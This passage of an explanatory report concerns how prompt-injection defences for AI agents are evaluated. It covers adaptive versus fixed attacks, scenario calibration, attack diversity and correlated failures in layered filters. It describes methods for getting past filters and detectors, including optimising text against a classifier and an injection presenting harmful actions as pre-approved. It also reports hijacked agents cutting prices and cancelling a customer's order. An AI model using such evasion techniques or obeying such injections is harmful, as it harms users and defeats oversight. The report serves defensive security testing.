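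The evasion cases belong to fifteen families, with about eight cases per family on average. Broadly, they write a file's location in a different form, call a command by another name, assemble it from pieces, use another programming language, hide the command among others or in a document, or reach the target through a link. Eight cases can reveal that a family gets through, but they are too few to rule it out. If eight independent attempts all fail, the family's true success rate could still be as high as 31%.

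Each case has a declared verdict, fixed in advance, that a sound security policy should return (allow, ask a human or deny). A separate field records the actual verdict, which shows whether the system was too permissive or too strict. Checking for both matters because some bugs make a system look safer. In one version, an undefined variable made two kinds of request fail every time, and the system recorded the failures as denials. In a suite made up only of attacks, those denials would have counted as an improvement.

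Five of the 122 evasion cases are the garbled commands that Windows could never have run. Jing left them in the frozen suite but excluded them from the main success rate, which covers the other 117 cases, and defined a second rate that includes them. Including them in the main rate could have helped the gate's score, but it could also have hurt it, because any the gate let through would have counted as successful attacks.

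The denominator of the success rate also changes when a system cannot receive some of the cases. Jing compared eight versions of the system, one of which accepts only structured requests and no free-form commands. Only 18 of the 117 evasion cases could reach that version, so its success rate isn't comparable with those of the others.

Each test case should produce evidence that its attack or fault actually took place. After a change to the software, one of the deliberate faults silently stopped taking effect, and the share of cases in which the system failed closed appeared to fall from 87.5% to 81.2%. The figure returned to 87.5% once Jing got the fault working again. In separate sandbox tests, some attacks at first never reached the agent, which can easily be mistaken for a successful defence.

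### Choosing scenarios by difficulty

Calibration means trying out scenarios before the main test and revising or dropping those that are too easy or too hard. If every attack in a scenario fails or every one succeeds, the scenario cannot show which defence is better.

Jain and colleagues had a language model propose scenarios, which they then revised or rejected. They tested the candidate scenarios with three pairings: the same model as attacker and defender, a strong attacker against a weak defender, and a weak attacker against a strong defender. When the same model played both sides, they aimed for an attack success rate between 30% and 70%. The other two pairings show whether the success rate depends on the models' skill. If the weak attacker does better than the strong one, the success check may be faulty.

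The first round of screening used ten runs per pairing, so the measured success rates were imprecise. A scenario with a true rate of 20% would land in the target band about a third of the time. Difficulty also depends on the models, and Jain and colleagues calibrated the scenarios using GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini. When they later ran the 21 final scenarios 50 times each on another model, gpt-oss-20b, only one had an ASR between 30% and 70%. Seven were above 70% and nine below 20%. The invoice attack succeeded in 44 of 50 runs on that model, but in none of 45 runs against Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

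The choice of scenarios strongly affects the overall ASR. For gpt-oss-20b, the ASR across all 21 scenarios is 38.3%. Dropping the nine scenarios below 20% would have raised it to 64.5%, and dropping the seven above 70% would have lowered it to 12.6%. An ASR from a calibrated suite can be useful for comparing defences on the same scenarios, but it does not predict how often attacks will succeed in practice.

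Even a comparison between models depends on the mix of scenarios. In a scenario about protecting another user's password, attacks succeeded in 30 of 60 runs against Opus and 3 of 60 against Gemini. In another, where an author forges new review scores for a rejected paper, attacks succeeded in none of 60 runs against Opus and 26 of 60 against Gemini. A suite with more scenarios of one kind could reverse the ranking. Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that calibrating with GPT models may have influenced which weaknesses their suite contains.

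### Many attacks, few techniques

An attack suite can grow a great deal without testing anything new. Counting distinct texts doesn't solve this, because two models writing freely will hardly ever produce identical text, even when they use the same trick. Jain and colleagues counted successful attacks against Opus after removing exact duplicates. Their three attacker models had 15, 3 and 7, and the combined total was 25, so no two models produced the same text, though they may have used the same tricks.

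He et al. studied the effect of training a model on a large collection of attacks. They collected the attacks with two published tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which train a language model to write injections by rewarding it for each one that works. Both tools attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded at least once on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

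The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, and tested both copies on 40 cases from AgentDojo with three attacks from outside the collections. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of cases and the copy trained on the smaller one in 27.5%.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that this is 19 cases against 11. If the two copies were equally vulnerable, a gap of that size would still appear about one time in ten (treating the two results as independent). The experiment had three other set-ups, and the differences there were only one or two cases:

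| Model and training method | Larger collection: cases hijacked | Smaller collection: cases hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation of good behaviour | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of good behaviour | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

The results support the claim that a larger collection does not guarantee a better defence, but they are only weak evidence that it makes a defence worse. The 40 cases were also unusually hard, because He and colleagues picked ones in which a fixed attack had already succeeded against the untrained Qwen3-4B.

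Their explanation is that the attack tools get stuck on one trick. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, repeating it earns the same reward as finding a new one. Both tools have a mechanism to encourage variety, but it responds to differences in wording. The RL-Hammer paper reports that the tool satisfied this mechanism by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

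To test this explanation, He and colleagues needed a measure of variety in technique. A language model first reads each successful attack and describes how it redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. Software turns each description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then looks for a small set of basic techniques that can be combined to reproduce all the vectors, by choosing D and Γ to minimise

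½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁.

X contains the descriptions, D contains 32 basic techniques, and Γ records how much of each technique goes into each description. The first term penalises poor reconstructions, and the second, weighted by α, penalises descriptions that use many techniques.

The researchers then take attacks from outside the collection, find the basic techniques closest to each, and have another language model grade how fully those techniques explain it. The grades, rescaled to between 0 and 1, form the Explainability Score. If a tool keeps discovering useful techniques, the score should rise as its collection grows. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two rounds of measurement.

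He and colleagues also built a tool that gives an extra reward for successful attacks that earlier techniques do not explain. It scored about 0.60, and the strongest attack on the Qwen3-4B copy trained on its collection succeeded in 20% of cases. But the tool also collected the most attacks, 8,299, so its collection differed in size as well as variety. The grading model has not been checked against human judgement, and the researchers do not claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the gap.

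Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which developers added machine-generated attacks, mostly based on two templates, to their training data. The attack success rate for an unfamiliar family then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

### Coverage grids

Technique coverage is the share of entries in a catalogue for which at least one attack succeeded. Damianakis and Psounis report it alongside ASR because the two can rank searches differently. In one test they cite, a search that mostly refined known attacks had an ASR of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that mostly explored new attacks had an ASR of 40.0% and found 81.

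Omitting a class of attack can make a defence look better but never worse. Let R_c be the share of cases in which an agent withstands the best attack from class c. An attacker can choose any class, so the agent's real robustness is the lowest R_c over all classes, and removing classes can never lower that minimum. The effect can be large. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker used a single technique that imitates the structure of a conversation. According to PIAtlas, the common agent benchmarks use only two to four of its six attack classes.

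A coverage grid shows such gaps by listing one set of categories as rows and another as columns, then counting the items in each cell. Chu used seven parts of an agent system and four kinds of timing as the categories, and sorted 116 research papers into the grid, counting a paper in every cell where it belonged.

| Part of the system | Within one model call | Within one session | Across sessions | Slow drift or dormant |
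|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 13 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Planning | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Memory | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Tools | 13 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Other agents | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Outside software and models | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Logs and oversight | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The first two columns of the grid held 105 of the 144 entries, and seven of the 28 cells had no published defence. The gap is even clearer in test suites. Chu examined ten agent benchmarks, including AgentDojo, and none tested attacks that cross sessions or lie dormant. The grid is only a rough guide, because one person sorted the papers and the counts reflect how much researchers have written about a threat, which may differ from how well anyone has tested it.

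The payments company can make its own grid, with channels down the side and timing across the top. An invoice that causes a wrong payment straight away belongs in a different cell from one that makes the assistant store false bank details and use them six weeks later. The delayed attack is harder to trace because the first session looks like routine filing and the later one looks like a routine payment.

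Filling every cell can take a lot of work. Five channels, two kinds of timing and the six PIAtlas classes make 60 cells. Thirty independent cases per cell, enough to bring the upper bound on the attack success rate down to 10% if no attack succeeds, would make 1,800 cases. Some cells can reasonably stay empty. For example, an assistant without memory needs no cross-session attacks. The evaluator should record the reason for each empty cell before the freeze, so that a buyer can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

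## Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt to the defence

Before a test, an evaluator can fix either a list of attack texts or a program that writes new ones during the test. The two approaches can give very different results. MetaSecAlign is a language model trained to ignore injected instructions, and its developers reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 2% with AgentDojo's standard attack texts. When Nasr and colleagues ran a search program against it on the same benchmark, the ASR was 96%.

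### Where the line falls

An attack is adaptive to some degree if the attacker used information about the particular defence under test to shape it, and fixed otherwise. The attacker can get this information by studying the defence's design, for example in a published paper, or by watching how the defended system responds to earlier attempts.

Suppose an evaluator runs a general-purpose search program against the payments assistant. The attack is adaptive even though the program contains nothing specific to the company's filter, because the texts it produces depend on what the filter let through. If the evaluator instead runs the program on a copy of the assistant without the filter and then tries the finished texts on the real assistant, the attack is fixed with respect to the filter.

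Nasr and colleagues are stricter, and count a generic program as adaptive only if somebody has adjusted it to the defence. Their results against a defence called MELON show how much the adjustment can add. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a neutral request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the same tool call appears both times. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, a search guided only by feedback, with no information about MELON's design, succeeded in 76% of cases. With full knowledge of the design, it succeeded in 95%.

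The opposite borderline case is a fixed set of attacks written by someone who has read about the defence. These attacks are adaptive because their author designed them for this target, but the author cannot revise them if they fail. If the author guessed wrong about the defence's weakness, the attacks may do worse than a generic search.

An attacker can also adapt by choosing among prewritten attacks without changing their text. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) simulates an attacker who has several families of such attacks and uses whichever works best against each defence. Any evaluator with a fixed suite can measure this with little extra work by reporting the ASR of the most successful family against each defence alongside the average.

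Sometimes the attack adapts to a stand-in for the defence being tested. *AutoDojo* searches for attacks on Progent while a cheap open model updates the policy, then measures the ASR with GPT-4o updating it instead. An attacker who practised on the real configuration could do better, so the measured ASR is a lower bound. A buyer therefore learns little from the word "adaptive" unless the evaluator also states what the attacker knew, what it could observe and how many attempts it had.

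### The precedent in image recognition

Researchers first met this problem with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. One popular defence added a second model, a detector, to recognise the altered images. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, showing that an attacker could fool the classifier and its detector at the same time.

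Many attacks on images follow the gradient, which shows how the model's output would change with each small change to the input. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described how a defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the underlying weakness. The standard attack then fails, so the defence looks strong in testing, although another attack would break it. Florian Tramèr and colleagues published a 2020 paper on adaptive attacks against such defences.

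Nasr and colleagues, who include Carlini and Tramèr, argue that researchers neglected these lessons when they moved on to language models. Many developers tested new defences on published collections of old attacks. Others ran a standard optimiser with little compute, which is less informative for text than it was for images. Such automatic methods broke image defences better than any person could, but text is harder to search. GCG, a well-known method, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a suffix of only 20 tokens.

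### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues describe an adaptive attack as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by trying them on the defended system, selects the most promising, and updates the way it proposes new ones. They used this loop in four forms:

| Type of attack | How it proposes texts | What guides it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Swaps tokens, using the model's internals to choose them | The probability of the output the attacker wants |
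| Reinforcement learning | An attacking model makes five attempts per session, and training rewards its best | A scoring rule written for each defence |
| Search | A language model rewrites earlier attempts, eight candidates at a time | The target's responses, and marks from 1 to 10 by a second model |
| Human | Contestants write and revise texts by hand | A live view of the agent's reasoning and tool calls |

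The researchers chose 12 defences. Three depend on the wording of the prompt, three depend on training the model, and four are filters. The other two, including MELON, use a test that the attacker supposedly does not know about. The researchers attacked each defence in the ways they thought most likely to work against it. Because the attacks differed, the results show whether a defence can fail but do not rank the 12.

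Four of the defences protect models outside an agent setting. Attacks using reinforcement learning beat RPO, a prompt-based defence against jailbreaks, in 98% of cases, and beat both StruQ and a training method called Circuit Breakers in every case tested. Against Data Sentinel, a detector with a hidden test, they made the model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

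The researchers tested the remaining eight defences on 80 cases from AgentDojo. MetaSecAlign is itself a model, and the other seven can be added to any agent. For those seven, the table compares AgentDojo's standard fixed attack with the adaptive search on two models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
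| Spotlighting (marks text by source) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden test) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a developer could have added any of the seven defences to that model and truthfully reported an ASR of zero. The adaptive search succeeded at rates from 47% to 81%. Small differences between these rates mean little with 80 cases. The researchers also left out some attacker goals for the Protect AI filter, which may explain why it appears to do worse than no defence.

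Some defences also helped a little against adaptive attacks. PIGuard lowered the ASR on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%. However, it reduced benign success as much as the Protect AI filter did, so a stricter filter is unlikely to solve the problem.

More than 500 people took part in the human contest, and at least one of them succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search program also attacked. The program succeeded in 69% of those scenarios within 800 queries. This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the program had one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two. The program and a single expert therefore performed fairly similarly, and the crowd's advantage probably came largely from its size and variety.

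### What the attacker gains from feedback

Adaptive tests usually allow many attempts, and extra attempts raise the ASR even if the attacker learns nothing from them. To measure how much the learning matters, Jain and colleagues had a language model attack for up to 15 rounds. In each round, the attacker had access to its earlier texts, the defender's replies and the feedback from the success check, while the defender started a fresh session. Each rate below comes from 315 contests.

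| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

In a one-round test, these models would have looked almost perfectly secure, and the rates were still rising in the final round. To separate the effect of learning from that of repeated attempts, Jain and colleagues ran three of the scenarios with and without the attacker's memory, allowing 15 attempts in each case. The attacker succeeded in 13 of 36 contests with memory and in none of 36 without it. In two of the 13, the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, which arguably did no harm, but excluding those two still leaves a large difference of 11 successes to none.

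An attacker without history sees neither the defender's replies nor its own earlier texts, so it may keep making nearly the same attempt. The experiment therefore measures the combined value of reading the replies and avoiding repetition. The benefit of history also depended on the attacker's skill. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved 11 of the 13 successes and GPT-5.4 achieved the other two, in 18 contests each.

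Attacks also succeeded less often when the defender remembered earlier rounds. In a separate experiment with Opus as the attacker, 17 of 54 attacks succeeded against a defender with this memory, compared with 31 of 54 against one that started afresh each round. An assistant that processes each invoice in a new session also starts afresh each time, which favours the attacker.

### Old attacks on a new model

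When a defence changes, an attack adapted to the old version becomes a fixed attack. Jain and colleagues saved 62 successful sequences of attack texts and replayed each one three times on each of the three models. The sequences worked in 67.2% of trials on the model they were developed against and in 11.8% on the other two. They transferred much better from GPT-5.4 to Gemini (26 of 36 trials) than from Gemini to GPT-5.4 (6 of 114).

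Running a library of past attacks on each new release can mislead a developer. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Google DeepMind. The company trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections, using attacks that had succeeded against earlier models, and then tested it on 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5.

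They then let three attack programs adapt to Gemini 2.5. In one scenario, the attacker hides instructions in a calendar event to make the model leak the user's passport number. In this scenario, the training only slightly reduced the success rate of TAP, a program that branches out from promising attempts and discards the rest, from 100% of test conversations on Gemini 2.0 to 94.6% on Gemini 2.5. It cut the success rate of a program that appends random tokens from 98.6% to zero. The 18% and the 94.6% come from different sets of cases, so they can't be compared precisely, but the researchers say they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had tested only the old attacks.

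Adapting does not always help the attacker. Shi and colleagues also tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 with the same three programs. They ran each program once against the undefended model, then tried the resulting attacks on the defended one, and once directly against the defended model. The adaptive attacks did at least as well as the transferred ones in 16 of the 24 combinations and worse in eight. They suspect a problem like the one Athalye and colleagues described, in which the search gets poor feedback from the defended model, but the defence remains vulnerable to attacks found elsewhere. A real attacker can try both kinds, so an evaluator should run both and report the higher ASR.

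### Attackers with full access

An attacker is best placed when it has access to the internals of both the agent and the defence. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) gave attackers this access when they tested eight defences in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They built two small agents, one on Vicuna-7B and one on Llama-3-8B, and used 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of hijacked tool calls.

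They matched the attack to the defence. For a filter that looks for improbable wording, they used an optimiser that writes readable text. For a classifier, they added a second aim to the optimisation and, where the two models divide text into tokens in the same way, minimised

α × L_attack + (1 − α) × L_detect.

L_attack is low when the agent is likely to call the attacker's tool, L_detect is low when the classifier is likely to judge the text harmless, and α sets the balance between them. Where the models split text into tokens differently, the optimiser minimised the two losses in turn. One classifier detected 61% of the original attacks, but after optimisation it detected 1% on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

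The optimised attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence. Without any defence, the benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded in 56% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. The optimised attacks would probably have beaten the undefended Llama agent as well, so the 9% was a poor estimate of its vulnerability, and the rise doesn't mean that the defences made it less safe. Zhan and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the agent produced the harmful tool calls, and their tests had no gate or sandbox to stop those calls.

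### Attackers trained at scale

Attackers outside a laboratory rarely have full access, but training can partly make up for this. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its main models. Each round of training starts with an ordinary agent task, a defending model, and one place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as a search result. The attacker gets a goal, tries out texts on the defender and submits a final version. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something an outsider could not control. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task. Both models then update before the next round.

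When trained against only one defender, early versions of the attacker settled on a narrow set of tricks, a problem that He and colleagues also found in smaller attack tools. OpenAI therefore trained the attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses, which rewarded it for probing each one.

Wallace and colleagues compared attackers against GPT-5.1, using scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. GPT-5.5, writing a single attack without access to the defender, did about as well as the human competitors. It did better when it could test its attacks first, and GPT-Red did better still. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues had found that a crowd of people outperformed automated attackers, so a trained attacker can now do at least part of the work that evaluators needed a crowd for. Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red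 would not produce.

The trained attacker, GPT-Red, was also effective against a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's ASR against that model was below 4%, with no other layers. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in the competition's published dataset, but people had written those for earlier models, so for GPT-5.6 they were fixed attacks. It did less well on other material that OpenAI had kept out of training, including the strongest half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks, with average robustness above 50% in each category and 89% in the best. The sub-4% figure is still impressive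 for a model facing an adaptive attacker alone, but OpenAI had used the same attacker to train the model. A later section discusses this kind of overlap.

### The case for requiring adaptive tests

Nasr and colleagues conclude that an evaluation has to include strong adaptive attacks to be convincing. Their argument can be set out as four premises:

1. A claim that a defence is robust covers the attacks people will try once it is in use, including new ones.
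2. Some of those people will study the defence or watch its responses, and change their attacks accordingly.
3. A low ASR against fixed attacks does not predict a low ASR against attacks changed in this way.
4. An adaptive test includes attacks of the kind those people would make.

It follows that a fixed test can refute a claim of robustness but cannot support one, while an adaptive test can do both.

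Premise 1 is partly a matter of definition. A company may claim only that its filter stops a certain list of known attacks, and a fixed test is enough to support that claim. Premise 2 is Kerckhoffs's principle applied to agents, and few security engineers would dispute it when money is at stake.

Strong evidence supports Premise 3. Attack success against GPT-5 Mini rose from 0% to 75% with no defence, and Gemini 2.5 resisted most old attacks but not new ones. But the evidence comes mainly from defences that interpret text, and even for those the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is not always large. Shi and colleagues found that a warning placed after the untrusted content, telling the model not to reveal private information, held the success rate of adaptive TAP to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. Such a warning may also stop the model from sharing information when the user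 wants it to.

Premise 4 is the most likely to fail in practice, because an adaptive attack can still be weak, as in the eight combinations where adapting made Gemini's attackers worse. A low ASR then reflects the attack's weakness more than the defence's strength. Running the attack with the defences off can reveal this weakness. A single success shows that a defence can fail, but even a good adaptive test gives the defence only limited support, because a better attacker might succeed where the tested ones failed.

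### Limited budgets

A common objection is that real attackers have limited time, money and access, so a test with hundreds of queries simulates an attacker the company will never face. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignore the resources an attack needs, because they are asking whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could defeat it in a day.

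The attacks in these studies needed little money or few queries. Shi and colleagues put the cost of a highly successful attack on the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash at under $10. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 46 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 38 and 110 on GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defence. These medians exclude cases where the search never succeeded.

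The attacker's access is a better reason for doubt than the cost of the attack, because those queries returned detailed feedback that a real fraudster would not get. Jain and colleagues' attacker had no successes in 36 contests once it lost its history. But a fraudster can build a similar assistant and practise on it, much as GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending machine. How well that works depends on how closely the copy matches the real one, since only 11.8% of Jain and colleagues' replays succeeded on a different model.

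The reply therefore justifies stating the attacker's budget, but not using only fixed attacks. A company can report its ASR after one, ten and 100 adaptive attempts, state what feedback the attacker had at each stage, and let a buyer decide which attacker is realistic. Fixed attacks still give a fair estimate of the danger from people who copy old attacks from the internet. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against such unsophisticated attackers.

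### Enforcement outside the model

Another reply is that the evidence for premise 3 may not extend to gates and other checks that enforce rules without interpreting text. Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL and similar systems because attacks on them were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Reading these systems' rules may give better evidence of robustness than any number of attacks, so the claim that only adaptive tests can give such evidence is too strong.

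*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* shows that a gate can block most of an attacker's calls even when the model rarely resists them. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the agent proposed the attacker's call in 84% of runs, but the gate's strictest policy let through only 7.7%, all in one task.

*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tests rule enforcement under adaptive attack. Its system, CoDA, applies a policy while the model is writing, so the model cannot produce a forbidden tool call. When sound policies were fixed before the attack, the attack success rate stayed at zero in all four AgentDojo environments. When a language model chose the policies, attackers breached them in around 10% of banking scenarios but in none of the other three environments.

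Progent may have the same weakness, because a language model writes its policy. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) targeted that model with an injection that presents the harmful action as a routine step with prior approval, hoping the model would add the action to the list of permitted calls. Qwen2.5-7B served as both the agent and the policy model. They used the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments, with every attacker goal, and ran the experiment three times.

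| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut the mean ASR from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did not raise it. This roughly matches the 0.5% to 4.2% that Progent's developers found when they attacked their own policy model, with GPT-4o as the agent. However, the defence also reduced the share of user tasks completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

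The adaptive attack's low success rate is weaker evidence for Progent than it appears. The workspace environment provides no evidence, because no attack succeeded there even without Progent. In the other two environments, the standard and adaptive results differ by only one to three cases per run. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that the milder wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey the injection at all. They did not run the adaptive attack on the undefended agent, so its effectiveness without Progent is unknown. If it would succeed in only 5% of cases there, a 2.6% success rate against Progent is unremarkable.

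They also name two harder attacks not yet tried. One would optimise the text using the model's internals. The other would use only calls that the policy already allows, which is the greater worry for the payments assistant, with its supplier list.

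## Attacks on several layers at once

Developers often estimate a defence stack's overall miss rate by testing each layer on its own and multiplying the individual miss rates. The result is correct only if the layers fail independently. An attacker who designs one attack for several layers looks for cases where the layers fail together, so the true miss rate can be many times higher than the estimate.

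### The argument for layering

Engineers call the use of several layers defence in depth, and often compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, because an attack gets through only where the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) supports the approach on the grounds that no single AI safety technique is reliable enough by itself. The numerical argument has three premises:

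1. Each layer misses only some attacks.
2. An attack succeeds only if every layer misses it.
3. The misses are independent, so an attack that got past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

If layer i misses a share mᵢ of attacks, the share that gets past all n layers is

m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same formula, with the same condition that the layers fail independently.

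Testing each layer is enough to check premise 1. Premise 2 holds if each layer can block an attack by itself, which excludes a filter that only adds a warning. Premise 3 is doubtful, and the answer depends heavily on it.

Suppose the payments company relies on an input filter, the model's training, and a gate that is itself a language model. Each misses 10% of attacks on its own. The table tracks 1,000 attacks through these three layers. In the second row, which uses invented figures, the model misses 60% of the attacks that passed the filter, and the gate misses 80% of the attacks that passed both the filter and the model.

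| | Past the filter | Past the filter and the model | Past all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Overlapping misses | 100 | 60 | 48 |

The ASR is 0.1% in the first row and 4.8% in the second. The company can't tell the two situations apart by testing each layer separately, because each layer on its own can miss exactly 100 of the 1,000 attacks in both. From the three 10% miss rates alone, the company can conclude only that the ASR is between zero and 10%.

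For two layers that see the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula:

ASR = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is zero if they are independent. In the second row, 6% of attacks pass both the filter and the model, so ρ is about 0.56. Because of that correlation, the pair misses six times as many attacks as multiplying p₁ by p₂ predicts.

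Some developers multiply their layers' failure rates even though they know the layers may not fail independently. *CivicShield* (2026), a seven-layer design for government chatbots, includes this calculation but acknowledges that three of the layers interpret meaning and tend to fail on the same attacks.

### Repeated attempts

Even a true success rate of 0.1% may be too high. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 4.8%, the attacker reaches the same chance after 20 attempts.

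A supplier who sends 1,000 invoices will probably attract attention, but one who sends 20 may not. Whether a patient attack is practical can therefore depend on how much the layers overlap.

### Why layers fail together

Layers can miss the same attack because their training data is similar. If the filter's developer and the model's developer both train on the same public collections of injections, a new kind of injection will be unfamiliar to both layers. Buying the layers from different companies may not help much. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, asked several language models to judge 560 proposed agent actions that a gate should block. Two of them each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action about 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. Pairs of judges from different companies overlapped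 nearly as much.

Yang's results are consistent with the training explanation but don't prove it. Some actions are harder to judge than others, and this alone can make two separately developed models fail together. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the extra joint failures, depending on the measure used.

Layers can also fail together because they read the same text. If a filter and a model both read an invoice, one convincing note in it about new bank details may get past both. Using adaptive search, Nasr and colleagues often found a single text that passed a filter and also worked against the model behind it.

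Feedback is the third cause. Suppose an attacker faces three independent layers, and each new wording has a 10% chance of getting past any one of them. If the attacker learns only whether the whole attack worked, success takes about 1,000 attempts on average. If each failure reveals which layer blocked it, and the attacker can keep whatever worked against the earlier layers, it takes about ten attempts per layer, or 30 in all. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the success rate of a single random attempt, but it badly underestimates an attacker who can work on one layer at a time.

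### Programs that failed together

Researchers tested the independence assumption long before language-model agents existed. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and running them side by side. If the versions disagreed, the system could take a majority vote. This works well if different programmers make different mistakes.

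Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began.

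The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. The test statistic in the paper implies that if the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

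Many of these failures came from the same misunderstandings. For example, the program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which it could do by measuring the angle they form. More than one programmer checked for an angle of zero and forgot 180 degrees. Similar teaching doesn't seem to explain the overlap, because the common faults the researchers examined involved programs from both universities.

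Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application. They claimed only that the benefit of multiple versions may be smaller than the theory predicts, not that multiple versions are useless. The experiment was controversial, and they later published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Butler and Finelli, writing at NASA, point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment can establish that separate versions of a program fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. Defence stacks have a milder form of this problem. To confirm a joint miss rate of 0.1% directly, the payments company would need to run about 3,000 independent attacks without a success. Multiplying the miss rates from three small tests takes much less work, but it assumes that the layers fail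 independently, which the large test would check.

### Weak defences in combination

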